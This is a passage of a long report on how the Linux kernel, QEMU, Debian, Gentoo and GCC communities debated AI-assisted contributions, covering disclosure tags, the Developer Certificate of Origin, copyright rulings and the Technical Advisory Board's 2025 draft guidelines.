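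This was a reply to wtarreau, who had predicted that in five to ten years there would be little difference between an AI assistant and a coworker. He expected later systems to have something like human short-term and long-term memory. khim thought such assistants were ten to twenty years away, or more, and both estimates were guesses. Levin's configuration files were a cruder remedy that already existed. Developers could write a correction down once, and every assistant that read the file would receive it. That might work for a formatting rule, but it would do less for the kind of analysis Viro had in mind. He said only people who can do that analysis themselves can teach it, and he thought that employing enough of them to train an AI model would cost far too much.

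Contributors who depend on LLMs might also fail to learn. This was part of the case for a ban that opponents of AI proposed in 2026 in Debian, a large volunteer project that packages Linux and thousands of other programs for installation. Their proposal, which appears in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), argued that such newcomers don't learn how Debian's packages and processes work, and so can't replace experienced developers who burn out. Bennée considers newcomers essential to QEMU too, since a few of the people who come to fix one annoyance stay and take on bigger jobs.

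A contributor who reads a maintainer's explanation can learn from it even if an LLM wrote the patch. That learning is lost when the contributor only passes messages between the maintainer and the LLM. Neither the kernel discussion nor Debian's proposal included figures on how common this is.

### Whether a ban would work

Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". He found the tools increasingly interesting, so he thought a ban would give up something of value. Rostedt had already accepted Levin's patch without noticing that an LLM wrote it, which suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce.

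Mark Brown, another kernel developer, feared that people would use LLMs without saying so whatever the project decided. He saw a case for encouraging them to be "open and honest about it", so that reviewers could take it into account. A ban would give contributors a reason to hide their use of LLMs, since admitting it would get their patches rejected. The project could then merge much the same code while knowing less about how it was written.

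Permission alone doesn't make people disclose their use of AI, as Levin's patch had shown, so Brown's approach also needs a disclosure rule.

A rule can have some effect even if it can't be enforced. Supporters of Debian's proposed ban conceded that it could be hard to enforce, but called it a statement of intent that they trusted the community to follow in good faith. The kernel already relies on good faith for sign-offs, since maintainers can't check where every line came from. But a ban would probably stop conscientious contributors, who are the most likely to check an LLM's work before sending it, and it would have the least effect on the people Hildenbrand and Viro were worried about.

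A ban can also protect developers from their own employers. In July 2026 Corbet pointed to an argument by Lyude Paul, a kernel developer, that some employees may be able to contribute responsibly without repercussions at work only if the rules go beyond "a person needs to own the code". Bennée replied that QEMU had adopted its ban partly out of worry that companies would force engineers to "vibe code" their contributions, that is, have an LLM write them with little or no checking. Under the ban, an engineer could tell a manager that the project wouldn't accept such code.

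### The same bar or a higher one

Levin, who wanted to work out what extra requirements AI-generated patches should meet, reminded critics how often people get code wrong. He said roughly 20 per cent of the commits in a release cycle are fixes. For a release the size of 6.19, that would be nearly 2,900 patches. If human developers need that much correction, it seems unfair to refuse an LLM's patch because it might contain a bug.

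The figure shows that much faulty code gets through human review. It is not an error rate for human patches, because one fix may repair a ten-year-old fault, and one bad patch may need several fixes. Comparing human patches with AI-written ones would also require the same figure for the latter, which nobody had. Even if LLMs made as many mistakes per patch as people do, ten times as many patches would contain ten times as many mistakes, for the same number of reviewers to find.

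In the quotations LWN collected, Ted Ts'o also described LLMs as the latest in a long line of tools that began with the stored commands of the Emacs text editor and included Coccinelle. "So in many ways, this is nothing new", he wrote. wtarreau thought that the project could hardly demand more of someone who had help from an AI than of someone who had help from a friend. He found it unacceptable for submitters to be unable to discuss a change, whether an LLM or a friend had written it or they had stolen it from another project.

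A higher bar, however, could mean either closer review or a stricter standard of quality. Rostedt and Stoakes wanted to read AI-written code more closely, which is compatible with holding all code to the same standard. Maintainers already read a stranger's patch more closely than a trusted colleague's. Closer review takes more time, so treating AI-written and human-written code fairly doesn't reduce the reviewers' work.

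### QEMU's ban

Hildenbrand pointed to QEMU as a project that refused such contributions. The patch that introduced its ban, *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs*, dates from June 2025, a few weeks before the kernel debate began in earnest. Under QEMU's *Code provenance*, the project declined any contribution that its developers knew or suspected to include or derive from AI-generated content. Contributors could still use AI to research a programming interface, look for faults or debug, as long as none of the output went into the patch.

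QEMU requires the same Developer Certificate of Origin as the kernel, and its stated reasons for the ban were legal, since contributors couldn't be sure of the copyright and licence status of LLM output. The policy didn't mention bad code or the burden on reviewers, so it was a precedent for a ban but not, at that stage, for the arguments about quality. It also left room for exceptions. In September 2025 *[PATCH] docs/code-provenance* proposed one for mechanical changes with little creative content, but the ban remained in force without it.

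Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU developer at Red Hat, proposed a broader relaxation on 29 May 2026. A complete ban had been easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable on its own, wrote Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, but better tools had made it harder to justify. He now gave reviewers' time as a reason for limits. AI makes a patch cheaper to produce without making it cheaper to review, he argued, and may even make review more expensive, because reviewers can't count on the sender having thought the whole patch through. He would have allowed four kinds of AI-assisted work:

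- mechanical changes;
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests;
- documentation and comments;
- tests.

Anything else would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was least enthusiastic about using AI for documentation. Code has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers can catch a false statement in a manual. He also pointed out that comments ideally record what the programmer intended. An LLM that writes them from the finished code can describe only what the code does, so readers lose a way of noticing where the code departs from that intent. Michael Tsirkin disagreed, arguing that AI helps non-native speakers write better English.

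Bennée supported relaxing the ban but called the 20-line limit "suboptimal". In his one serious experiment, the AI missed several special cases, mixed up separate concepts and failed to divide the work into clean steps. He thought LLMs did well on large but repetitive changes and poorly when a complex new behaviour needed small adjustments in many places. If he is right, a patch's length is a poor guide to its risk. Alexander Graf, who had sent QEMU a large AI-assisted series, doubted that any written rule about what LLMs do well would stay accurate for long.

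QEMU's developers have since replaced the ban. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report of 7 December, they now accept AI-generated code if the contributor takes responsibility for it and marks it with an "AI-used-for:" label. They have put off deciding on large changes because they don't yet agree. A person must write every message to a maintainer, although AI may correct the grammar. This rule addresses Hildenbrand's fear of questioning an LLM through an intermediary.

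### Debian, Gentoo and GCC

Debian's members voted on AI-assisted contributions from 15 to 28 August 2026, with eight proposals on the ballot. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. AI-assisted contributions must meet the same standards as all others, and Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test what they submit. It encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. In the published count (Debian, 2026), 287 voters preferred this text to a proposed ban and 115 preferred the ban. The ban would have changed Debian's Social Contract, the project's statement of its basic commitments, so it needed three times as many votes for as against. It got 144 for and 257 against. The winning text also beat a proposal that asked contributors to disclose substantial AI help, by 203 votes to 148.

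Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users mostly compile their own software, had taken the opposite approach on 14 April 2024, when its governing council banned contributions created with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) gives copyright, quality and ethics as reasons, and its paragraph on quality raises many of the points later made in the kernel debate. The council accepted that LLMs can be good assistants to careful people but didn't think it could rely on people being careful. It also objected to the "unfair human effort" that reviewers would need to find the mistakes. The council can reconsider the ban if someone makes the case for a tool without these problems.

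GCC, the collection of compilers that most people use to build the kernel, adopted its rules at the end of July 2026. GCC's *AI Policy* rules out "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. The limit is roughly 15 lines, according to lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026). GCC took it from the GNU project's guidelines for maintainers, where it marks the point at which copyright begins to matter. It would be a poor test of code quality, since one wrong line can break a compiler. Maintainers may accept shorter pieces, and test cases of any length. Contributors must mark all LLM-generated content with an Assisted-by tag, and a person who understands the change must submit it and be ready to answer questions. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

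## Copyright and the right to sign: the legal objection, July to December 2025

QEMU's ban and GCC's limit of about 15 lines both rest on copyright. Kernel developers raised the same issue in July 2025, when Babka told Levin he didn't know whether the copyright and licensing position was clear when an LLM wrote a full patch. If it was, he wanted the policy to state it.

One worry was that an LLM's output might contain somebody else's protected code, which the kernel would then distribute without permission. Another was that nobody might own purely machine-made code, in which case nobody could enforce the kernel's licence over it. Both can apply to the same patch, as Wol (2025) explained in a comment on LWN, in *Generative-AI guidance from the Linux Foundation*. US law gives copyright only to people, so an LLM adds no copyright of its own, but any protected material it takes in and reproduces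 still belongs to its owner. A 100-line patch could therefore contain 40 lines copied from a company's driver and 60 new lines that belong to no one.

### What a signer can honestly certify

The argument about copied code has four steps:

1. By signing off, a contributor certifies a right to submit the code under the kernel's licence.
2. An LLM may reproduce protected code from its training material.
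3. The contributor cannot tell whether it has done so.
4. The contributor is therefore certifying something they don't know.

Clause (b) of the Developer Certificate of Origin covers earlier work that, as far as the signer knows, has a suitable licence. A developer who adapts a file from another project can read the licence notice at the top, but one who submits LLM output may not know whether there was any earlier work. That developer can sign honestly, but the maintainer learns nothing from the sign-off. Clause (a), for the signer's own code, is not limited to what the signer knows. If the LLM copied the code, a signer who relied on that clause has unknowingly certified something false.

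A reader called cyphar, commenting on Corbet's June 2025 article about Levin's patch, went further and argued that no clause fits LLM-written code, so the sign-off is invalid whatever the courts decide about copyright. The argument is strong for a patch like Levin's. Levin wrote no part of it, an LLM is not a person who could have certified it to him under clause (c), and clause (b) applies only to code based on an earlier work that somebody can identify. But on such a strict reading, people could hardly sign for the output of the kernel's own style checker either, which can rewrite a faulty line automatically. They have done so for years, and the guidelines now in the Linux kernel documentation state that the certificate's rules "have covered many tool-generated contributions". Most LLM patches also change existing kernel files, so clause (b) can at least cover the code they started from.

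That precedent settles whether a person may sign for a program's output, but not what the person knows about that output. Pinchart's distinction between LLMs and fully predictable programs matters here because an LLM's output depends on code in its training data that the developer has never seen.

Readers of Corbet's article also argued about how likely copying is. mb, a programmer who later described Gemini finding his networking bug, said that LLMs don't usually copy. He thought a model, like a person, should be allowed to learn from proprietary code and then write something new. laarmen replied that this was too simple, and pointed to the "clean-room" rules of Wine, a program that runs Windows software on Linux. In a clean-room project, one group describes what the original program does, and a second group that has never seen the original writes a replacement from the description. mb answered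 that this is a precaution against accidental copying and the law doesn't require it. He suggested doing the same with LLMs by feeding one model's output into another. That would lose most of the protection, because the second model may have trained on the same original code.

cyphar thought the comparison with human learning failed in law. He said that the copyright in a program's output depends on the copyright in its input, so a court could treat an LLM's output as a kind of collage of its training data. No court had adopted that view of LLMs generally, and mb was right that infringement depends on what a particular output contains. But "usually" is a weak assurance for a project as large as the kernel. If 1,000 patches in each release were AI-assisted and one in 500 of those contained copied code, every release would add two such patches.

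Some vendors offer to pay if this happens. Another reader, geofft, quoted Microsoft's September 2023 promise to defend commercial customers sued over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment, if they had used its filters. The promise helps the contributor's employer but doesn't cover a phone maker that ships the kernel. It also doesn't give the kernel a licence for the copied code, so the developers would still have to remove it.

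### The Linux Foundation's guidance

When Babka asked about copyright, Levin referred him to guidance by the Foundation's lawyers. Under the Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development*, contributors may submit code that AI tools generated in whole or in part, and projects should develop and review it like any other code. It sets two conditions:

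- The tool's terms of use must not restrict its output in ways that conflict with the project's licence or policies.
- If the output includes other people's copyrighted material, the contributor should confirm that they have permission to use it, and pass on the attribution and licence terms.

Individual projects may adopt rules of their own. Levin said that, as the kernel had none, this was in effect its policy already.

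Michal Hocko, a kernel developer at the Linux company SUSE, called the guidance "quite vague". He quoted both conditions and asked how a maintainer could know whether an AI tool met them, adding, "Is that my responsibility?" Levin replied that maintainers know this from the sign-off, exactly as they know that a human contributor hasn't copied code with an incompatible licence, and that their only duty is to make sure the tag is there.

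This answers Hocko's question about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the person responsible can do what the guidance asks. Someone who copies a function from another project by hand knows its source, but someone who gets the same function from an LLM may not know that the other project exists. Corbet made a similar point in August, saying that people who submit LLM-generated patches are unlikely to be better able than maintainers to judge the patches' copyright status.

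The condition about other people's material has another weakness, since it applies only once the contributor knows the output contains such material. The Linux Foundation mentions tools that suppress output similar to third-party code, or that flag the similarity and show the licence. These tools are useful, but they can only compare the output with code they have access to, and they may miss a passage in which the LLM has renamed variables and reordered lines.

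The condition about terms of use is easier to meet because a contributor can read the terms, but finding the right ones takes some care. *Generative AI Tool Terms*, a draft by the Apache Software Foundation, another large host of open-source projects, has contributors first identify the tool, the plan they pay for, the model, any special features, and whether they used a website, an editor or a programming interface. They can then look up the terms that apply. The draft gives contributors the kind of practical steps that Hocko found missing, but it covers only contract terms, so contributors must still check separately for copied material.

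Hildenbrand doubted that the industry's assurances were neutral. He quoted QEMU's explanation for its ban, that AI vendors may claim there is no licensing problem but have "an inherent conflict of interest" in promoting that view. Levin thought QEMU had been smart to be cautious, since it had neither the lawyers nor the interest to handle an open legal question. He said the kernel belongs to the Linux Foundation partly so that it has lawyers for such questions, and that he would like to think the Foundation had no conflict of interest. But its members include Google and Microsoft, which sell coding assistants. That doesn't make the guidance wrong, but the fact that the lawyers work for the Foundation isn't enough to dismiss QEMU's complaint about vendors.

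Stoakes objected to using the guidance as the kernel's policy. He said that most maintainers didn't know it existed and that its own text lets a project override it. Levin then agreed to leave it out of the argument and rely on the sign-off alone. When Rostedt asked whether AI-generated code was "really legal", Levin again answered that the certificate settled this. Jiri Kosina, another SUSE developer, proposed assuming for now that the Foundation's statement and the certificate dealt with the legal side, so that the developers could discuss who understood the code.

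### Employers' permission and the kernel's own code

The question came up again at the Maintainers Summit in December 2025, where Kroah-Hartman agreed with Levin that the Developer Certificate of Origin already covers the matter. He was right that it identifies who is responsible, but it can't make copied code legal. Under US copyright law, someone who distributes infringing code can be liable even if they acted in good faith, so a kernel user could not defeat a claim by producing the contributor's sign-off. The sign-off would help show that the project hadn't copied knowingly, and it would identify someone to ask.

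Ted Ts'o compared LLM output with patches that people send without their employer's permission. An employer commonly owns the code that its employees write for their jobs. An employee who signs off on such code without permission certifies a right they don't have, and the maintainer can't tell. The kernel project has accepted this risk since 2004. Ts'o's comparison suggests that maintainers can also accept the risk of undetected ownership problems in LLM output.

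The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expects maintainers to verify the origin of each patch, which they have never done. It works less well for contributors. An employee can ask their employer, who can fix the problem afterwards by giving permission. An LLM user may have nobody to ask, because they don't know whose code the model might have copied. A dispute with an employer also usually affects one person's or one company's patches, while a ruling against a popular model could affect patches from hundreds of unrelated people.

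Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics drivers, said that if an LLM did copy code into a kernel patch, the code would probably come from the kernel itself. Code from a web browser or a database is of little use in a driver, because the kernel has its own functions, data structures and style. Many copies of the kernel's source are public, and a coding assistant usually has the relevant kernel files in its context when it writes a patch. Levin's patch is also consistent with this, since its nearest known predecessor was his own patch from 2012. Kernel code comes under the kernel's licence or a compatible one, so copying it from one file to another is usually harmless.

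Airlie's "usually" leaves room for exceptions. Many graphics drivers carry the permissive MIT licence so that other operating systems can use them, and code from a file under the stricter GPL would not be allowed there on MIT terms. A driver for new hardware may also resemble the manufacturer's driver for another system more than anything in the kernel. More importantly, Airlie was estimating the most likely source of copied code, while the risk of a lawsuit comes from the less likely sources. SCO's claims, too, were about code from outside the kernel. His remark is a reason to think that harmful copying will be rare, but nobody at the summit had measured how often it happens.

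### Court rulings on training and copying

In the best-known US case about a coding model, *Doe v. GitHub*, a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot, which they said reproduced open-source code without its copyright notices and licence terms. In 2024 the judge dismissed their claim that the companies had unlawfully removed copyright notices, because the programmers hadn't shown Copilot producing identical copies of their code. He let a claim for breach of open-source licences continue, and allowed the programmers to ask an appeals court whether the copies had to be identical. These rulings didn't decide whether a developer who submits Copilot's output infringes copyright.

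Cases about books have gone further, but they mostly concern training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge ruled in June 2025 that training an LLM on lawfully bought books was fair use and so needed no permission. The writers who sued had not alleged that the model gave users copies of their books, so the ruling offers little guidance on output that does copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because ChatGPT reproduced well-known song lyrics in response to simple prompts. That case was about songs and German law, but companies distribute the kernel in Germany too.

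The licensing questions about training were still undecided in June 2026, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026). The Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects and enforces their licences, expected the courts to need years to answer many of these questions. It also warned against concluding too early that LLMs are tools for stripping copyright from open-source code. Corbet had predicted in August 2025 that maintainers would have to decide about patches long before the courts finished.

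### If a court rules against a model years later

Rostedt warned at the summit that, because of this delay, the kernel could accept code written with a particular model and other developers could build on it years before a court ruled against the model. A reader of Corbet's June article had raised the same worry, that follow-up changes might be affected too. The reader was less concerned about AI in the older stable versions, which the project could abandon if necessary, unlike mainline.

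How much work the ruling would cause depends on what exactly the court decides.

| What a court might decide | What kernel developers would have to find | Value of a tag naming the model |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained the model unlawfully | Perhaps nothing, as the ruling concerns the company's own copying | Little |
| The model copied parts of one particular program | Kernel code that resembles that program | Some, because it shows where to look first |
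| Everything the model writes derives from its training code | Every patch written with the model | Great, if contributors used the tag |

Laurent Pinchart argued in 2025 that standard tags would help track down copyright problems. Corbet later recalled this as one of the two main reasons for the Assisted-by tag, along with finding security faults typical of a particular model. If a copyright ruling went against an LLM, developers could use the tag to identify commits that might be affected. Corbet would not guess whether the tag would prove useful for either purpose.

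If the ruling is of the broadest kind and the tag names the model, developers could list the tagged commits and use Git to find which lines from those commits are still in the kernel and who has changed them since. But the tag doesn't identify which lines the LLM wrote and which the contributor added. Developers would have to ask the contributor, who may have changed jobs or forgotten, or treat the whole patch as suspect.

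They would also miss every patch whose author didn't disclose the tool. In July 2026 Corbet counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total, and said that many contributors were ignoring the rule. If LLMs had helped with 20 per cent of the commits, a search for the tag would find only a quarter of those commits, so a missing tag wouldn't show that a patch was written without an LLM. The shorter tag that the Linux kernel documentation later prescribed, "Assisted-by: LLM", would be even less useful here, because it doesn't identify the model and so doesn't show whether a court has ruled against the model's developer.

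Krzysztof Kozlowski, a kernel developer, asked in July 2026 what anyone would do with the list. He asked whether the developers would go through the history and revert the commits if a court ruled that a model trained on BSD-licensed code produces works derived from that code. His example would probably be one of the easier cases. BSD licences let others reuse the code if they keep the copyright notice, so the developers might only have to add the missing notices, if they could identify the copyright holders. Proprietary code would be much harder to deal with. Reverting a three-year-old patch can break everything built on it, so somebody who hadn't studied the disputed code might have to write a replacement, and the old version would still be in millions of devices.

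The list would still have some use, despite Kozlowski's question. A company that received a legal demand would want to know quickly whether it was dealing with ten commits or ten thousand, even if it couldn't remove them all. But the tag would only be a place to start looking. A text comparison with the program that the court named would also find copied code in untagged patches.

The tag is also poor evidence for the defence. To answer SCO, Torvalds had needed to show how his code came about. An "Assisted-by" tag naming a model shows only that the model was used. The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that contributors disclose the tool, its version and how it helped, in a machine-searchable form in the commit log. It also recommends that they save their prompts and notes, and that the project archive these as if they were part of the source code. These records could show that a developer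 had worked towards a solution step by step, but not what the model had drawn on from its training.

### Code that nobody owns

The worry about missing copyright stems from the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL-2.0). This is a "copyleft" licence, which uses copyright to keep software open. Anyone may change and redistribute the kernel if they offer recipients the source code under the same licence. A company that distributes a modified kernel without its source has no permission to copy it, and the copyright holders can sue, but the company needs no permission to copy code that nobody owns.

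A lack of copyright would not keep AI-generated code out of the kernel, because public-domain material is compatible with every open-source licence, as the OpenInfra Foundation's AI policy points out. The problem would arise if someone later took the code out of the kernel and put it into a closed product.

US law is clearer on whether AI output can be copyrighted than on AI training. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The appeals court did not rule out copyright in works that people make with the help of AI.

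In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not generally give a user enough control over the output to be its author. A person can, however, have copyright in their own material that is still recognisable in the output, in creative changes to the output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of its parts. The Office decides case by case.

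This gives different results for different kernel patches. Cook could probably claim copyright in what he added to his two test patches, if it was creative enough. His claim to the camera-driver fix, where the LLM wrote every character, would be much weaker. If there is only one sensible way to correct a line, a short fix may have no copyright even if a person wrote it.

For the kernel as a whole, the effect is small as long as people have written most of it. Contributors keep the copyright in their own code, so a company that ships a kernel still needs their permission even if one driver in it is unowned. If that driver works on its own, the company could extract it and use it elsewhere without following the GPL, but it couldn't do the same with the rest of the kernel. The Conservancy gives a related reason why AI-assisted patches stay under the project's licence. Most developers have the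 assistant modify an existing codebase rather than start from an empty prompt, and if that codebase is under a copyleft licence, their changes must be too.

### Would missing tags make the GPL unenforceable?

In October 2026, after the developers had agreed to drop the tag, a blogger argued in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) that dropping it would let companies get rid of the GPL. The blogger reasoned that AI output has no copyright in the United States, and that the Copyright Office protects a partly AI-generated work only if the owner discloses which parts are AI-generated. Without tags, nobody can tell which parts of Linux those are, so nobody could claim copyright in Linux, and US companies could turn it into a closed product.

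The passage the blogger quotes from the Office's guidance does not support this conclusion. It is about how to fill in an application to register a copyright. Applicants may claim "their own contributions" and should describe them separately from the AI-generated material. Registration matters because the owner of a US work normally needs it before suing. But copyright begins when a person writes the code, and under the guidance a programmer doesn't lose it because somebody else's patch lacks a tag. A developer who wrote a scheduler by hand in 2015 can register it without knowing how anyone made a network driver in 2026.

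The tag would not have met the Office's request anyway, because applicants have to describe what the human made and what the AI made, and an Assisted-by line gives only the name of a tool for a whole patch. The developers also did not decide to give up all disclosure. The blogger quotes Corbet's report that the information should go into the cover letter, where it will be harder to find but won't disappear.

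According to a remark from the same meeting, some developers were concerned about companies using LLMs to help maintain private kernels. The blogger also took this as a sign that those developers understood the danger to the GPL, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention copyright. The GPL has always let a company change the kernel for its own use without publishing anything, and LLMs make that easier whether or not anybody tags patches. The blogger concedes that the case law isn't settled.

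A narrower version of the argument does hold. If a contributor sues over a driver written in 2026 with a lot of AI help, the defendant can answer that a machine wrote the parts the defendant copied. The contributor then has to show which parts are their own. A good record from the time would help, and more cases could depend on such evidence as AI writes a larger share of new code each year. The contributor's drafts and saved prompts would be far better evidence than a tag.

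A tag could even help the defendant by listing commits whose copyright it could dispute. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer who wanted to end the disclosure requirement, complained in mid-2026 that it "brings in undefined legal status". An LLM's part in a patch has the same legal status whether or not anyone discloses it. But a permanent label makes it easier to question that status in court, both for someone who says the kernel copied their code and for a company that wants to avoid the GPL.

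## The advisory board's draft and the Maintainers Summit, October to December 2025

The Technical Advisory Board published its own draft on 27 October 2025. Hansen (2025) sent it to the kernel mailing list as *[PATCH] Documentation*, a 92-line file headed "Kernel Guidelines for Tool Generated Content". He called it the joint work of all the board's members and said he had only formatted it and written the changelog.

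The board had started the draft months earlier, when Rostedt learned of Levin's patch and raised it at a meeting. Levin, who was also a member, agreed that he should have been more open. Rostedt later said the members expected AI-written patches to become much more common. They decided to deal with disclosure first and leave aside whether the kernel should accept such patches. According to Hansen, most of the text existed before developers began discussing topics for the Maintainers Summit that summer, but the board then gave it low priority.

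### What contributors would disclose

The guidelines applied when a tool, rather than one of the people who had signed off on the patch, had created "a meaningful amount of content" in it. The board didn't define a meaningful amount, but gave examples of what the guidelines did and didn't cover.

| No disclosure expected | Disclosure expected |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | Having AI write the changelog, or translating it from another language |
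| Completing names, standard code and trivial patterns while typing | Having ChatGPT write a function that sorts a list |
| Purely mechanical changes, such as renaming a variable | Running a Coccinelle script |
| Reformatting code | Applying a correction suggested by a tool, such as the kernel's style checker |
| | Having Gemini write a file and then cleaning it up by hand |

The board drew the line for disclosure close to where Rostedt had in July, but it was stricter on one point. Contributors were to name any tool that had found the problem, even if a person then wrote the fix. When in doubt, they were to disclose. Levin's patch for 6.15 would have required disclosure for both its code and its changelog.

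Under the draft, contributors would have to name their tools, say which parts of the patch the tools had affected and include the input, such as a Coccinelle script. If most of the code came from a few short prompts, they would include the prompts; for a longer session, a summary was enough. This information would go in the changelog and cover letter, in the contributor's own words. The draft included no tag, although developers had spent much of July arguing about which one to use. A reviewer would learn more from such a description than from a tag, but anyone looking for all the patches written with one model would have to search changelogs that were each worded differently.

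The last part let maintainers treat a tool-generated patch like any other, reject it outright, or review it more closely. They could also suggest a better prompt, ask how the model was trained, or ask the contributor to show that they understood the code. These options would give maintainers who declined AI-generated code the written backing that Rostedt had wanted for them.

The board wrote about tools in general because it didn't want to make new rules. In the changelog, Hansen described the text as a clarification of what the kernel community had expected for years. Developers already included their Coccinelle scripts, and academic researchers already had to disclose the tools they used to find bugs. Rostedt saw AI as a more advanced version of the existing tools and thought that spelling out the expectations for those tools would help with AI too. Anything beyond that was for the summit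 to decide.

### Product names and a second version that few people saw

Corbet, also a board member, replied the same day. He suggested a generic term in place of ChatGPT and Gemini, and a file name that described the file's contents. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the project to support the Rust language in the kernel, had also thought of replacing the product names or mentioning open models, but noted that developers were plainly using commercial ones already, since Gemini appeared in the commit history and Claude on the mailing list. Replying to Hansen's posting, Levin agreed that the documentation shouldn't name proprietary brands. Stoakes had objected to Levin's own configuration files in July for much the same reason. Levin still wanted contributors to name the tools they had used.

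Hansen posted the second version, *[PATCH] [v2] Documentation*, on 5 November, changing ChatGPT to "a chatbot" and Gemini to "a LLM". Cook, Kroah-Hartman, Ojeda, Williams and Shuah Khan, who maintains the kernel's self-tests, soon approved it. Hansen had sent it to the main kernel mailing list (lkml), which is public, but had copied in only other board members by name. Babka wrote that "nobody reads lkml today", and on 10 November he forwarded the draft to the lists for the summit and the development process. LWN had mentioned it the day before.

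Stoakes, who had asked for this kind of document in July, found out about it from social media. On the kernel developers' social network, where he posts as ljs, he complained that certain people seemed to be trying "to force through AI policy without community engagement". He allowed that this might not be what was happening, but thought appearances mattered because the headlines he had warned about in July would bring "a sea of AI slop". (AI slop is the developers' term for low-quality machine-made contributions that the sender has not understood or checked.) He also disliked having a committee decide in private when one member was a loud advocate of AI who worked for Nvidia, though he conceded that one could say something similar of nearly everyone in technology.

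On the mailing list he was milder and called much of the text great. Rostedt told him that they had forgotten to copy people in and had not meant to exclude anyone, and that the patch should perhaps have been labelled "RFC". Corbet said the draft was meant as a starting point for the summit in Tokyo, where starting from scratch was unlikely to get them far. Stoakes replied that nobody had explained this in the posting. The complaint was fair, since five people had by then approved the text as if it were ready to merge.

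His prediction about the press did not come true that month, at least at heise online, a German technology news site. Leemhuis reported in *Linux* that the guidelines were under discussion, and focused on what Torvalds thought of them.

### "Just talk about tooling"

Torvalds had joined the discussion on 10 November. He thought the rule should "literally just talk about tooling" and not treat AI as special. When developers make a change with sed, a program that replaces text in files, they say so in the changelog, and they include the command if it is at all complicated. He wanted people to do the same with AI, and remarked that its scripts are called prompts only "because AI is so 'special'".

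Mike Rapoport, who works on memory management, objected that AI can generate code from scratch and in bulk, while the older tools only transform existing code. Torvalds called this a difference of degree. H. Peter Anvin, another kernel developer, said the difference was mainly copyright. Torvalds answered that the kernel contains several million lines of AMD graphics headers, which some program must have generated from descriptions of the hardware. The kernel developers hadn't asked AMD for the program or its input, only for the usual sign-off.

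The AMD headers show that the kernel has long accepted generated code based on a signature. They are less useful as a comparison with LLMs, because AMD presumably knew where its hardware descriptions came from, while an LLM's user doesn't know what the model draws on. They also don't fit Torvalds's rule well, since AMD never gave the explanation he now wanted from people who use AI.

Tony Luck pointed out that, unlike a script, an LLM probably won't produce the same output twice from the same prompt. A reviewer can run a Coccinelle script and check that the result matches the patch, but a prompt only shows what the contributor asked for. Luck thought prompts might still be worth including.

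Stoakes accepted most of Torvalds's argument but thought LLMs differed in one important respect, which he called "submitter/maintainer asymmetry". Using Coccinelle takes some understanding, which keeps the number of patches down. With an LLM, he wrote, "any idiot" can send hundreds of patches that look plausible at a glance, and maintainers have to deal with them all. Torvalds was describing what a contributor should write about a tool, and for that purpose an LLM does resemble sed. But a rule about describing tools does not limit the number of patches, which was Stoakes's concern.

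Ts'o doubted that disclosure would help maintainers recognise slop, since the people who sent it might not admit to using an LLM. He also said that, when it came to legal liability, he would be happier not knowing. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, thought contributors should probably name the AI, so that the project could find and remove its code if something turned out to be wrong with it.

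### Who may say no

Stoakes wanted the document to start out strict, because the developers could relax it later. He asked for a plain statement that the kernel would not accept patches from people who didn't understand them, and for a warning about volume. He also argued that maintainers must be able to refuse such patches in bulk. Under the draft, maintainers could reject a patch outright, "as with all contributions", but Stoakes said that in memory management a maintainer who refuses a patch has to explain at length. Rostedt answered that maintainers already turn away spelling and style fixes to existing code without discussion.

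Neil Brown, another kernel developer, wanted Hansen to remove the words "Reject it outright". He argued that he might be tempted to say less about a tool if he thought a maintainer might refuse his patch just for involving one. Mark Brown had made the same argument against a ban in the summer.

Hansen agreed that the wording might push an unscrupulous contributor towards concealment, but said that the document wasn't written for such people. He thought it would be silly for a maintainer to reject everything that a tool had generated, and "equally silly" to deny maintainers the right to bar a particular tool from their part of the kernel. If a maintainer refused too often or for bad reasons, Torvalds could step in. The wording stayed in the document. But Neil Brown had been describing his own temptation to conceal, and he was hardly an unscrupulous contributor. The more often maintainers used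 their right to refuse, the more an honest contributor would risk rejection by disclosing.

Hansen said that the requirement to understand submitted code was not specific to AI. He had seen people update somebody else's old patches for the current kernel and post them without a clear idea of how they worked. He proposed a short general rule that contributors must understand and be able to defend what they send, and Stoakes accepted it. Hansen also suggested letting maintainers give generated patches a lower priority. Stoakes liked this too but still wanted a sentence about volume. He proposed a warning that maintainers were more likely to reject or postpone generated patches sent in unreasonable numbers. Rostedt thought volume was outside the scope of a document about transparency.

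Ts'o expected maintainers to cope with a flood of AI slop, but at the expense of newcomers. Stoakes had compared mass refusal to throwing out the baby with the bath water, and Ts'o agreed that the system would survive but said "it might suck to be the baby". He said maintainers already quietly ignore certain people known for unimportant patches. With more slop they would do this more often, and they would spend their time on people they already knew because they couldn't tell a beginner who was still learning from someone pasting in an LLM's output.

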